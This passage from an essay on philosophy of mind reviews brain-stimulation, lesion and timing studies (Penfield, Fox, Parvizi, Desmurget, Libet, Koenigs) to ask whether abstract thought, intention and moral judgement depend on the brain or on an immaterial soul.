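Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, mapped the effects of stimulation across the whole cortex using the records of 67 epilepsy patients at Stanford. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' brains to find where their seizures began. A neurologist passed a current of 2 to 10 milliamps through 1,537 sites, one at a time, and asked the patients whether they noticed any change. If they noticed nothing, he raised the current up to the safe limit. A site is called silent if stimulation even at that limit has no effect that the patient or an observer notices.

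In 116 sham trials, the neurologist pressed the same buttons and asked the same questions but sent no current. Patients reported an effect in 11 of these (9.5%), and one patient accounted for five of the false reports.

Stimulation produced an effect at only 573 of the 1,537 sites (37.3%). The researchers assigned each site to one of seven networks, groups of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together.

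| Network | Main role | Sites | Share that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Movement and touch | 291 | 54.6% |
| Visual | Sight | 182 | 51.7% |
| Salience | Noticing what matters | 210 | 49.5% |
| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 71 | 39.4% |
| Frontoparietal | Working through problems | 169 | 32.0% |
| Limbic | Emotion and reward | 195 | 24.1% |
| Default | Memory, imagination, and thinking about oneself and others | 419 | 20.8% |

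Of the effects of stimulating the visual network, 87% were visual, mostly simple things like flashes of light. The default network responded much less often, but its effects were more varied and included emotions and memories. Its true response rate may be lower than the measured 20.8%, because many of the effects came from sites near its borders, which may belong to neighbouring networks.

The networks most active in abstract thought are among those where a current is least likely to have any effect, which is a problem for the claim that the brain would respond with abstract thoughts if it produced them. In *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, Fox notes that the nineteenth-century pioneers of stimulation had already found silent regions at the front of the brain. Dary and Lopez (2023) report in *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* that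 stimulating the outer front part of the frontal lobes does not seem to change patients' conscious experience. Yet damage there can leave people unable to plan or keep a problem in mind, so people need this region for thinking even though stimulating it seems to evoke nothing.

Two studies from 2026 show that a brain site is not necessarily inactive or unimportant when stimulating it evokes nothing the patient reports. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) examined the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, on the inner surfaces of the brain's two hemispheres. They stimulated 660 sites in 63 Stanford patients, and counted an effect only if it could be repeated, grew with the current and never occurred in a sham trial. Patients reported something in 3 of 1,837 sham trials.

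About 16% of the sites produced a simple sensation or movement in part of the body. Another 13% produced what the researchers called complex experiences, such as floating in space, or a sense of foreboding combined with a will to persevere. Most of the rest produced no response. Responsive and unresponsive sites lay side by side, sometimes less than 5 millimetres apart, and the strength and duration of the current did not explain the difference.

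To find out why stimulation evoked an experience at some sites but not at neighbouring ones, the researchers sent single pulses into the same sites in 28 of the patients and recorded where in the brain the signals arrived. Responsive sites were strongly connected to the back of the insula, which handles sensations from the body, and their silent neighbours were not. The researchers did not block these connections, so they can't be sure that the connections made the difference. The detailed comparison also covered only simple sensations, because the complex experiences were too varied. But the finding suggests that a patient notices a current only if it reaches the right places elsewhere in the brain.

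In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) stimulated the insula in 50 patients and got a response at 51% of sites. Stimulating the back of the insula produced pain, warmth and tingling. Stimulating the middle produced nausea, waves of feeling in the chest or throat, and sometimes anxiety. At the front tip, 81 of 93 electrodes (87%) evoked no response, although the current was as strong as elsewhere.

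The researchers also recorded activity in the insula while 35 patients did an attention test, clicking a mouse for common items and holding back for rare ones. When a rare item appeared, activity rose much more at the front tip than in the rest of the insula. The same happened when six patients clicked only for the rare items, so holding back alone did not explain the activity. The front tip also had strong connections with the frontal lobes. It was active when patients had to notice something and change what they were doing, but stimulating it with a current produced nothing they could report.

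Josef Parvizi, a Stanford neurologist, worked on all three of these studies, and some patients may have taken part in more than one. All the patients had epilepsy, and although the researchers excluded sites with abnormal activity, independent teams still need to repeat the findings.

### Why no abstract thoughts?

Fox and colleagues suggest why a current that works well in the visual cortex might fail in the default network. A pulse directly affects about 500,000 cells. In the visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to similar things, such as light in one part of the scene, so the pulse produces something like a signal the brain normally receives. In the default network, each cell responds to a mixture of things, so the pulse excites cells whose combined activity doesn't represent anything in particular. The default network's regions also have many long-distance connections, which may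 carry the current away before it has much effect. The researchers say the exact cause is still an open question.

Neuroskeptic compares electrical stimulation of the brain to hitting one piano key over and over. This produces only an annoying noise, but that doesn't show that something magical happens when a pianist plays a Mozart concerto. The comparison explains why stimulation fails as a test for a soul, but it doesn't rule one out, because a concerto does need a pianist and a dualist could say that the soul plays the brain.

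Egnor replies that Penfield did sometimes activate whole networks, since he evoked complex memories, but still evoked no abstract thoughts. But the memories came from the temporal lobe, and activating a memory network shows little about the networks people use for reasoning. Memories are also already stored in the brain, so a small cue may be enough to bring one back. Reasoning to a new conclusion takes a series of steps, and a pulse lasting a second or two is unlikely to produce them in the right order.

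There is evidence that a current works badly in these networks besides its failure to evoke thoughts there, so physicalists have not simply made up this explanation to save their theory. Fox and colleagues used brain scans of other people to rank the networks by their distance from the networks that handle the senses and movement. The ranking closely matched the response rates, with a correlation of 0.96 across the seven networks, and of 0.82 when they divided the cortex into seventeen. The idea of an immaterial intellect gives no reason to expect this pattern.

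A current through one electrode in the visual cortex usually produces only a spot of light, and for a long time surgeons could not reliably make patients see shapes. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and their colleagues stimulated several electrodes in quick succession to trace the shapes of letters, and both blind and sighted people could recognise them. The earlier failure was due to the crude method, so explaining it does not require a soul.

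However, this explains only why stimulating these networks usually does nothing. In Fox's study, stimulation did produce effects at 87 default sites and 54 frontoparietal sites. The researchers sorted every effect in the study into eight categories, including memory, emotion and language, none of which was for abstract thought. Why did none of these patients report thinking of, say, a rule of arithmetic, which is stored in memory just as a childhood scene is? The physicalist can answer that there were few responses, that many came from neighbouring networks, and that evoked memories are also rare and vague. These answers are reasonable and consistent with the absence of such thoughts, but they do not predict it.

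Some stimulations may also have evoked thoughts that the patients didn't report. A patient who sees a flash knows that the surgeon caused it, but if she suddenly thinks about prime numbers, she may assume that her mind has wandered. Fox and colleagues think that this can't account for the whole difference between networks, because their patients rarely reported effects during sham trials and were good at describing strange experiences. But sham trials show only that patients seldom imagine effects. The researchers admit that they could not measure how often patients miss real ones.

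Failing to evoke an experience is poor evidence that the brain doesn't produce it. Parvizi and colleagues evoked warmth or pain at 56 pairs of electrodes in the insula but never evoked cold. The failure to evoke abstract thought is stronger evidence than the failure to evoke cold, because surgeons have failed for much longer and in many more places. But both sides think that feeling cold depends on the brain, so stimulation can fail to evoke something that does.

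Egnor's list of four kinds of response is also incomplete. Dary and Lopez mention a review of reports from 1937 to 2022 that found 221 patients whose sense of their own body changed during stimulation. Some felt that they had left their bodies or that a limb was not theirs. These experiences go beyond ordinary perception because they change who or where patients take themselves to be, though they are not abstract thoughts.

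### Stopping a thought

Electrical stimulation can interrupt an ability as well as evoke an experience. Surgeons use this to find the areas a patient needs for speech, by asking her to talk or name pictures while they stimulate her brain. One of Fox's patients could not repeat "If she comes, I will go" until the current stopped. If stimulation can also interrupt reasoning, Egnor is wrong to treat reasoning as something it cannot affect.

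Speech arrest alone doesn't show that stimulation stops thought, because a person who can't speak may still be thinking. Penfield described a patient who could not name a picture of a butterfly during stimulation. When the current stopped, he explained that he couldn't get the word, so he had tried to think of "moth" and couldn't get that either. He had understood the picture. A dualist could say that his intellect was working normally and that the current blocked only the brain mechanism it uses to find words.

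In 1967 the Harvard Crimson reported a lecture in which Penfield said that experiments of this kind implied that the brain stores concepts and words in different places. He later became a dualist, but at the time he placed concepts, the raw material of abstract thought, in the brain.

Surgeons have since tested abilities other than naming. In 2002 Hugues Duffau and colleagues operated on an awake patient with a tumour in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and asked him to do arithmetic. Stimulating one place disrupted multiplication, another subtraction, and a third both. A general loss of speech or attention would not explain why he could do one kind of arithmetic but not the other.

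Duffau's group has also used a test of meaning that needs no words. For example, the patient sees a picture of a pyramid and chooses whether a palm tree or a pine tree goes with it. Stimulating certain pathways under the cortex makes patients choose wrongly or say that they no longer know. They can see the pictures, but they can't work out how the things in them are related.

Thomists think that during life the intellect relies on material from the senses and imagination, so they can answer that the current disrupts thinking by disturbing that material. Multiplication may also depend on memorised tables, and Aquinas assigned that kind of memory to the body. This answer is consistent, and it means that Thomists, like physicalists, should expect stimulation to interrupt reasoning.

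But the claim that an immaterial intellect needs the brain's help weakens Egnor's argument. If that need means interruptions can't count against such an intellect, it is unclear why a failure to evoke thoughts should count in its favour. The evidence would support Egnor only if physicalists had good reason to expect a single electrode to produce a thought, and the mapping studies suggest that they don't.

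### Seizures and thoughts

Seizures are a natural version of the same experiment on a much larger scale, because abnormal activity can spread through a whole network. Stimulation and seizures often produce the same experience. In *Direct cortical stimulation–evoked symptoms in the human temporal pole*, 17 of 50 patients recognised what they felt during stimulation as part or all of their usual seizures. Egnor has argued that seizures also support his view, since they make people jerk, smell things or feel afraid, but never make them do calculus.

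Some seizures do involve thinking. In "forced thinking", a seizure begins with a thought the patient can't get rid of and often feels compelled to think. Penfield and Herbert Jasper described such cases in the 1950s and linked them to the frontal lobes. Other patients have ecstatic seizures, in which they feel great clarity and certainty, as if everything suddenly made sense. Fabienne Picard and her colleagues have traced these to the front of the insula, and stimulation there has reproduced the feeling in a few patients.

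In a rarer kind of epilepsy, mental arithmetic, chess or a difficult decision can set off a seizure, even when the person is sitting still. Such seizures would be puzzling if reasoning took place entirely outside the brain, but a Thomist could say that the images and memories the intellect uses overexcite the brain.

None of these patients works out a theorem because of a seizure. Forced thoughts are usually fragments or repeated phrases, and feeling certain is not the same as reasoning. Egnor can therefore say that the brain supplied words or a feeling while the intellect did nothing, but he could say the same about almost any thought an electrode might evoke. If a current made a patient think that seven is prime, he could call it a memory from school.

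Surgeons would probably have to make a patient reach a new conclusion by a series of valid steps to evoke a thought that a dualist could not explain away. No current technique controls the brain nearly that precisely, and seizure activity is far too disorderly. Beauchamp and Yoshor stimulated a handful of electrodes in patterns that made patients see letters. If surgeons could one day stimulate thousands of points in chosen patterns and still could not evoke reasoning, that would be much better evidence for an immaterial intellect than Penfield's results are.

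## Are intention and purpose produced by the brain?

Penfield made much the same argument about the will as about the intellect. When he touched the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles, a patient's hand might close or her arm might rise. He often asked patients about these movements, and in *The Mystery of the Mind* he wrote that they always answered, "I didn't do that. You did." According to the post *Why pioneer neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield said the mind is more than the brain*, his point was that he could not make patients believe they had caused the movement. Penfield concluded that the will is not in the brain.

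The patients' answers alone don't support that conclusion. The motor cortex is the last cortical stage before a command leaves for the spinal cord. If the brain forms intentions, it forms them mostly in other areas, which an electrode on the motor cortex bypasses. An identity theorist should therefore also expect patients to disown the movement, as people disown the kick when a doctor taps their knee.

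Penfield's claim is a stronger challenge to physicalism if it means that no electrode anywhere in the brain could give a patient an intention that felt like her own. Nobody had published a counterexample by the time he died in 1976.

### Urges to move

The supplementary motor area lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, just in front of the part of the motor cortex that controls the foot. Fried, Katz and colleagues tested it in 13 people with epilepsy who had strips of electrodes implanted on that surface (*Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, 1991). Over several days after the operation, the researchers passed a current between neighbouring electrodes for up to five seconds while the patient named pictures on cards. They raised the current in small steps, to 10 milliamps at most, and ignored any response that came with an epileptic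 discharge.

Electrical stimulation had an effect, usually a movement, at 129 of the 299 sites. At 15 sites, in four patients, it produced an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen. One woman felt an urge to move her right leg inward at 4 milliamps, but at 5 milliamps her right shoulder rotated instead. At another site she felt an urge to move her thumb and index finger, and a stronger current again moved her shoulder. At some sites a stronger current never produced a movement, so the urges were probably not just a faint feeling of the movement that the current was about to cause.

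Penfield had stimulated the same area and published the results in 1951. Fried and colleagues suspected that earlier surgeons missed the urges because these often appear only at currents slightly too weak to cause a movement. A patient who thinks the surgeon is looking for movements may also not bother to mention an urge. If so, we can infer little from the absence of urges in Penfield's records.

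But such urges are rare. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 452 stimulations of the inner surface of the frontal lobes in 38 epilepsy patients. Only two stimulations produced an urge to move without a movement.

An urge is also not a decision. Yong (2009) reports in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* that the urges Fried evoked felt irresistible, as if beyond the patients' own will. They may have been like the urge to cough, which a person feels as hers but doesn't choose. Penfield could have accepted that the brain produces urges and still held that something else decides whether to act on them.

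### Wanting to move and believing one has moved

Michel Desmurget and colleagues came closer to evoking an intention in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009). They stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery to remove brain tumours. Stimulating the lower right parietal lobe made patients want to move the left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the lower left parietal lobe made them want to move their lips or talk. None of them moved. At higher currents, patients believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

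Patients described these experiences without prompting, using words such as "will" and "desire". Discover's *Found a Part of the Brain That Makes You Want to Move* describes a 76-year-old man who, when asked whether he had moved, said he had wanted to roll his tongue. Unlike Penfield's patients, he didn't say the surgeon had done something to him.

Stimulating the premotor cortex, just in front of the motor cortex, had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied it. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and turned his forearm, then said he had felt nothing.

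| Area stimulated | Did the body move? | What patients said |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex (Penfield) | Yes | The surgeon did it |
| Supplementary motor area (Fried) | Often, but not when they felt only an urge | They felt an urge to move |
| Lower parietal lobe (Desmurget) | No | They wanted to move or, at higher currents, had moved |
| Premotor cortex (Desmurget) | Yes | They had not moved |

Seven patients is a small sample, especially when split between two brain regions, and tumours can disturb the surrounding tissue. Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010), in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, suggested that patients' illnesses might explain why different surgeons got different results, so they tested healthy volunteers. In one experiment they blocked the arm's nerves with a tight cuff, and in another they numbed and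 paralysed the legs with a spinal anaesthetic, so that no signals could pass between limb and brain. Magnetic pulses over the motor and premotor cortex still made the volunteers feel that the limb was moving. Pulses over the control area, the back of the parietal lobe, had a weaker effect.

These results conflict with Desmurget's on which brain area matters, because his patients felt nothing when he stimulated their premotor cortex. But Christensen's team asked about the feeling of movement, not about wanting to move. They also confirmed that people with healthy brains can feel a movement that isn't happening.

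*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions*, a later study, supports Desmurget's finding about the premotor cortex. Surgeons asked awake patients to keep performing a hand movement and to say whether they were doing it correctly. Stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but in eight of nine trials the patients said they were still doing the movement correctly. Stimulating the area that handles touch also stopped the hand, but those patients noticed every time. So stopping the hand with an electrode was not enough to cause the false reports.

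A believer in the soul can explain the premotor results by saying that the soul relies on the brain for information about the body, and that the current blocked this information. The parietal results are harder for her to explain, because the current gave the patients new wishes. If the brain only passes on what an intact mind wants, as one version of the instrument theory holds, a disturbance might block a wish to speak or distort how it is expressed, but it shouldn't create a new wish that the patient recognises as hers. To explain these results, a dualist has to accept that brain activity can produce wishes in the soul.

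These wants were much less than a plan. At a higher current, one man said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" People who decide to speak usually know roughly what they mean to say. The current made him feel that he had spoken, but apparently gave him nothing he wanted to say.

### A will to persevere

Purposes usually last longer than the wish to move a hand, and people often pursue them despite obstacles. *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation of the Human Cingulate Gyrus* (2013), by Josef Parvizi and his colleagues, describes two epilepsy patients with electrodes in the anterior midcingulate cortex, deep on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. When a current stimulated this area, both patients expected a challenge and felt determined to get through it. One compared the feeling to driving towards a storm that he had to cross. Their hearts beat faster, and they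 had sensations in the chest and neck.

The controls were good for such a small study. According to HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?*, neither patient felt any of this when the researchers stimulated sites only 5 millimetres away or pretended to switch on the current. So the patients can't have been reporting only what they thought the doctors hoped to hear.

The neurologist William Seeley, who was not one of the researchers, said in Quanta Magazine's *Inside the Brain's Salience Network, the Will to Press On* (2013) that the patients' language fitted his view that this network detects important challenges and responds to them. Another scientist, quoted by National Geographic, had proposed that the area assesses whether an action is worth the effort. He found the match between his theory and the patients' reports striking, but said it called for as much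 caution as the findings themselves.

In the larger Stanford study by Lyu and colleagues, roughly this part of the cingulate cortex responded more often than any other region examined. Patients noticed a change at 71% of its sites on the left and 58% on the right. But the study includes the two earlier patients, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding about the will to persevere.

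The patients felt determined, but not to do anything in particular. One of them compared the feeling to driving into a storm, though he had no actual journey to complete. A runner who wants to finish a marathon has a goal, reasons for it, some idea of how to reach it, and a feeling that she must keep going. Parvizi's team evoked only the feeling. The result is still awkward for anyone who thinks that willpower belongs wholly to the soul, since determination is a large part of what people mean by willpower.

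### Does the brain decide before we do?

In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet, an American physiologist, tried to measure when people form an intention to move. He asked volunteers to watch a spot travel round a clock face and make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they told him where the spot had been when they decided to move. During the task, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before voluntary movements.

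When volunteers reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. They reported deciding to move only about 200 milliseconds before it, about 350 milliseconds after the brain activity began. *Free will debates* (Klemm, 2010) describes the conclusion many people drew, that the brain decides unconsciously and the person becomes aware of the decision afterward. Libet himself thought that people still had time to veto a movement after becoming aware of the intention.

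If the brain does decide first, a conscious act of the soul can't start the movement. This is less of a problem for identity theorists, who can call the early activity the unconscious part of deciding. But Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, points out that identity theory fits the results whether or not the conscious intention helps to cause the movement, and that dualists can interpret them in their own way.

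There are also good reasons to doubt that the brain had already decided when the readiness potential began. Klemm argues that people can't time their own decisions accurately enough by introspection. In one later experiment, magnetic pulses applied to the front of the supplementary motor area after a movement led volunteers to report an earlier time for their intention to move, so their reports must have depended partly on brain activity after the movement.

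The readiness potential began earlier, about 1,050 milliseconds before the movement, when Libet's volunteers said they had planned ahead. Liljenström suggests that the others may have planned a little without remembering it, since they all knew they had to move soon.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation in 2012. They suggested that the readiness potential is mostly random drift. In their model, a quantity *x* represents how close the motor system is to moving, and it changes at each small step of time Δ*t* as follows:

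*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + (*I* − *k*·*x*(*t*))·Δ*t* + *c*·*ξ*·√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which *x* leaks back down, and *ξ* is a new random number at each step, scaled by *c*. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Without the random term, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, just below the threshold, and the person would never move. The noise pushes *x* over the threshold at an unpredictable moment.

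To see a readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Because every recording ends with *x* at the threshold, *x* is usually fairly high just before that, and the average shows a smooth rise. Averaging a river's level over the weeks before each flood would give a similar curve, but that would not show that each flood began when the curve started to rise.

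Schurger's team tested the model by sometimes interrupting volunteers with a click, the signal to move at once. Volunteers responded fastest when the voltage had already drifted in the right direction before the click, although they couldn't have known it was coming. On this account, the decision happens when *x* reaches the threshold, which may be close to the time people report. This removes much of the conflict between Libet's results and a conscious will. The model doesn't support the existence of a soul, since random activity in the brain is enough to explain when the volunteers moved.

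A brain-scanning study by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) seemed to go further than Libet's, because it detected signs of a choice up to ten seconds in advance. Volunteers chose freely between a left and a right button. According to Liljenström, software predicted the choice from the scans with at most about 60% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. That accuracy could easily reflect a slight leaning towards one hand, which the volunteer was still free to ignore.

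All these volunteers were also making choices that didn't matter. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared such choices with ones that did, by asking volunteers to choose between two charities. In some trials the chosen charity could receive $1,000, and in others both charities would get the same amount whatever the volunteer chose. They found a readiness potential before the arbitrary choices, but it was largely absent before the ones that mattered. We may therefore learn very little from Libet's method about how people decide to change jobs or keep a promise.

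### An intention without a movement

Intention and movement normally happen so close together that researchers can hardly tell which one a brain signal corresponds to. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, separated them in a 27-year-old man whose hands were paralysed by a spinal cord injury. Software used signals from 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex to detect when he was trying to close his hand, and a device then stimulated his forearm muscles to close it.

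In the experiment he held a ball, squeezed it when he felt the urge, and heard a tone 300 milliseconds later. The researchers could leave out any of these steps. They could close his hand when he had no intention of closing it, much as Penfield did, or detect his intention and leave the hand still. He watched a clock like Libet's and reported when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved or when the tone had sounded. The experiment took 12 sessions, about 35 hours in all.

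When the participant intended to move, cells in his motor cortex became more active even if no movement followed. On average, this activity began 14 milliseconds after the moment he said he had formed the intention. The researchers put little weight on such a small difference and treat the two as simultaneous to within about 120 milliseconds. Of the 66 single cells examined, the firing rates of eight varied with the reported time of the intention, and only one cell's varied with the reported time of the movement.

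Earlier recordings showed that some cells in the supplementary motor area and nearby regions changed their activity 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before people reported an intention. Noel and colleagues suggest that a slow build-up in those regions may produce the experience of intending, which arrives at about the time the activity reaches the motor cortex.

The study is clearly limited because it involved one man with years of practice at using the device, and he misjudged time badly, placing his hand movements almost half a second too early. The pattern across many cells, unlike the average firing rate, also distinguished intended from unintended movements about 1,100 milliseconds in advance, well before he reported any intention. The researchers stress that the results are correlations and that stimulation should be the next step.

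These findings are correlations, so a dualist can say that a person's soul formed the intention and the motor cortex responded at once. The earlier activity in other brain regions is harder for her to explain. If a conscious act of the soul were the first cause of a movement, we shouldn't expect brain cells to start preparing for the movement a second before that act. She can reply that these cells prepare the options or produce the desire, and that the soul then chooses. That is possible, but it gives the soul a smaller role than most people who believe in one would expect.

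### People who stop wanting to act

Some patients with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes lie still and hardly speak, although they are awake and not paralysed. Doctors call the severe form of this condition akinetic mutism and milder forms abulia. If a soul supplied our purposes and merely used the brain to carry them out, brain damage might instead leave a person full of plans that she couldn't act on.

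The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a woman who became like this after a stroke. Several weeks later, when she had recovered her speech, he asked her about the time she had been silent. She remembered it and said nothing had stopped her from talking. "I really had nothing to say," she told him.

People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, often have a great deal to say and work hard to say it. If this woman's will had been intact despite her brain damage, she should have remembered a similar struggle, or at least some frustration. It is also hard to argue that her soul had purposes that her brain failed to record, because she remembered the period and what it had been like.

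Surgeons see a milder version when they remove the supplementary motor area. Fried and colleagues note that patients then usually make far fewer spontaneous movements, and often speak very little, but recover within a few weeks. A physicalist would say other parts of the brain have taken over the work, while a believer in the soul might say the soul has learned to use those parts. Recovery also depends on a bundle of fibres that starts in this area. According to *Awake Craniotomy for Gliomas in the Non-Dominant Right Hemisphere*, 13% of patients can be left with permanent problems if surgeons fail to spare it. Stimulating such fibres during an operation can stop a patient's movements or speed them up against her will.

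Damage can also remove awareness of an intention. Yong reports that people with parietal damage can say when they began to move but not when they decided to. This fits well with Desmurget's finding that electrical stimulation of the parietal lobe evokes the experience of wanting to move. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion in humans* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of evidence to longer tasks. It reports that damage near the area Parvizi stimulated disturbs a brain signal that normally accompanies reaching a goal.

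These cases make it very hard to believe that the will stays intact whatever happens to the brain. But they don't refute the dualist view that the soul needs a working brain to form any purposes while it is joined to a body.

### Swinburne's reply

Richard Swinburne, who holds this kind of view, argues in *Mind, Brain, and Free Will* (2013) that our intentions cause events in our brains. He accepts that brain events produce desires, which happen to us, but he holds that an intention is something we do, by trying to bring something about. On this view, Fried and Desmurget evoked desires in their patients but did not make any patient's soul form an intention. The distinction has independent support in ordinary experience, since everyone sometimes has a strong urge and decides not to act on it.

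Desmurget's results at higher currents fit Swinburne's view less well. The patients believed they had moved, and people who think they have licked their lips usually also think they meant to. Swinburne could answer that the patients were mistaken about what they had done, as a man with a missing leg may be mistaken about an itch in his foot.

Swinburne also has an argument against anyone who uses experiments like Libet's to show that conscious intentions never affect the brain.

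1. To show this, a scientist has to know when people's intentions occur.
2. She can find out only from what they tell her.
3. Their reports are good evidence only if the conscious intentions helped to cause them.
4. Speaking involves events in the brain.
5. So she must assume that conscious intentions affect the brain in order to show that they don't.

This is a serious problem for epiphenomenalists, who think that experiences have no physical effects, but not for identity theorists. They agree that intentions cause people's reports, because they think intentions are brain events. To use the argument against them, Swinburne must first show that an intention isn't a brain event, and timing experiments can't establish that.

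### Which experiment could decide?

No one has yet used an electrode to give a patient a considered plan, with reasons for it. The closest experiments have shifted very simple choices. In 2010 Flavio Oliveira and colleagues asked right-handed volunteers to reach for targets with whichever hand they liked. A magnetic pulse over the left parietal lobe made them use the left hand more often, mainly for targets that either hand could reach easily. Pulses over the right parietal lobe had no such effect. However, most of us choose which hand to use without thinking, and few people would regard that choice as an exercise of the will.

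A better test would use a choice people care about, such as which of two charities should receive a large sum. Surgeons would stimulate a patient's brain in some trials and only pretend to in others, and neither she nor the person questioning her would know which trials were real. If the current reliably changed her choice, and she defended the new one with reasons and regarded it as her own, Penfield's claim about the will would be false for considered decisions as well as urges. Noel and colleagues suggest recording from the brain during stimulation to check whether the current produces the kind of activity that normally leads to action. Without that check, a failure to change her choice would mean little, because the current might only have disrupted the cells' normal activity.

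Even a success wouldn't force Swinburne to give up his belief in the soul, since he could say that the current changed what the patient wanted most and that her soul went along with it. He thinks people usually act on their strongest desire. In his view, the soul makes an independent contribution when someone's strongest desire conflicts with what she believes is right, as when she badly wants to keep a wallet she found but decides to return it.

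Researchers could in principle test that claim. They would first need to predict people's ordinary choices very accurately from earlier brain activity. If they could then predict decisions about lost wallets just as well, they would have found no sign of a separate contribution from the soul. If those predictions kept failing however many cells they recorded, and only when duty conflicted with desire, Swinburne would have evidence that no physicalist expected. Nobody can run this test yet. Brain scans predict even a choice between two buttons only slightly better than guessing. Electrodes inside the brain predict simple movements much better, but they record only a tiny fraction of its cells.

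## Is moral reasoning done by the brain?

A person who returns a lost wallet because keeping it would be wrong must first judge that keeping it would be wrong. Aquinas assigned such judgements to the intellect, which he thought uses no bodily organ. If he was right, we might expect brain damage to confuse people's moral judgement in general, or to stop them expressing it. It would be more surprising if damage in one area made people give a certain kind of reason less weight, and damage in another made them give it more.

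### Dilemmas and damaged brains

Most of the experiments use short invented stories. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would turn the trolley but not push the man, although the numbers are the same. Psychologists call the answer that saves more lives "utilitarian", after the theory that we should do whatever has the best results overall. They call the refusal "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. People can give a utilitarian answer without accepting utilitarianism.

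Koenigs, Young and colleagues put 50 such questions to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). Four had suffered a burst artery in the brain and two had had tumours removed. Their intelligence was generally normal and they still knew the usual moral rules, but their families and doctors reported that they showed very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and with 12 people whose brain damage had spared the areas thought to matter for emotion.

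| Kind of question | Number | Example | Answers after ventromedial damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | Would you steer a harvester down the path with more turnips? | Like the other groups' |
| Moral, impersonal | 11 | Would you keep the cash from a rich person's lost wallet? | Like the other groups' |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Would you leave an injured hiker by the road to protect your leather seats? | All said no, like nearly everyone else |
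| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Would you shoot a dying sailor so that the rest of a submarine's crew has enough oxygen? | Yes more often than the other groups |

On the high-conflict questions, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If a healthy person had a 40% chance of saying yes, an odds ratio of 4.7 would give a patient about a 76% chance. The patients were more likely to say yes on all 13 questions. The two comparison groups answered alike, so the difference wasn't a general effect of brain damage.

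The patients still cared about harm, since they refused to leave the hiker or abandon a baby. Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew two rules, that it is wrong to hurt people and that it is better to save more lives. When the rules conflict, most people feel a strong aversion to killing someone with their own hands. The patients lacked that feeling, so they chose the option that saved more lives.

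McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the same questions to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men. An autoimmune brain disease had shrunk the patients' hippocampi and left them with poor memory for events. They did as well as the healthy men on a test of abstract reasoning but chose the utilitarian answer less often, the opposite of what happens after ventromedial damage.

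The researchers also measured emotional arousal through tiny changes in sweating and found more of it in the patients. The patients said they had gone by instinct. The healthy men said they had also pictured what would follow from each choice and weighed the later benefits. People with hippocampal damage struggle to picture scenes, so the researchers suggest that the patients felt the horror of killing one person but could hardly imagine the people they would save.

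These are only 11 patients, and comparing them means comparing results from two laboratories. But other researchers have repeated the frontal result. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a paper about people who have trouble recognising their own feelings, cites nine other studies with similar findings. Their participants include people with frontal head injuries or frontotemporal dementia. In one study, patients with ventromedial damage showed less arousal than usual when they considered harming someone personally.

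### Judging people by what they meant

If one hunter shoots another, we want to know whether he meant to. According to MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*, Liane Young, Rebecca Saxe and their colleagues reported in 2010 that they could make people give less weight to intentions by using transcranial magnetic stimulation to disturb the right temporoparietal junction. This patch of cortex, above and behind the right ear, is very active when we think about other people's beliefs and intentions.

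In one experiment, volunteers received TMS for 25 minutes, then read stories and rated what people did in them from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In the other, volunteers received half-second bursts just as they made each judgement. The first experiment had eight volunteers and the second had 12, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*. In one story, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed.

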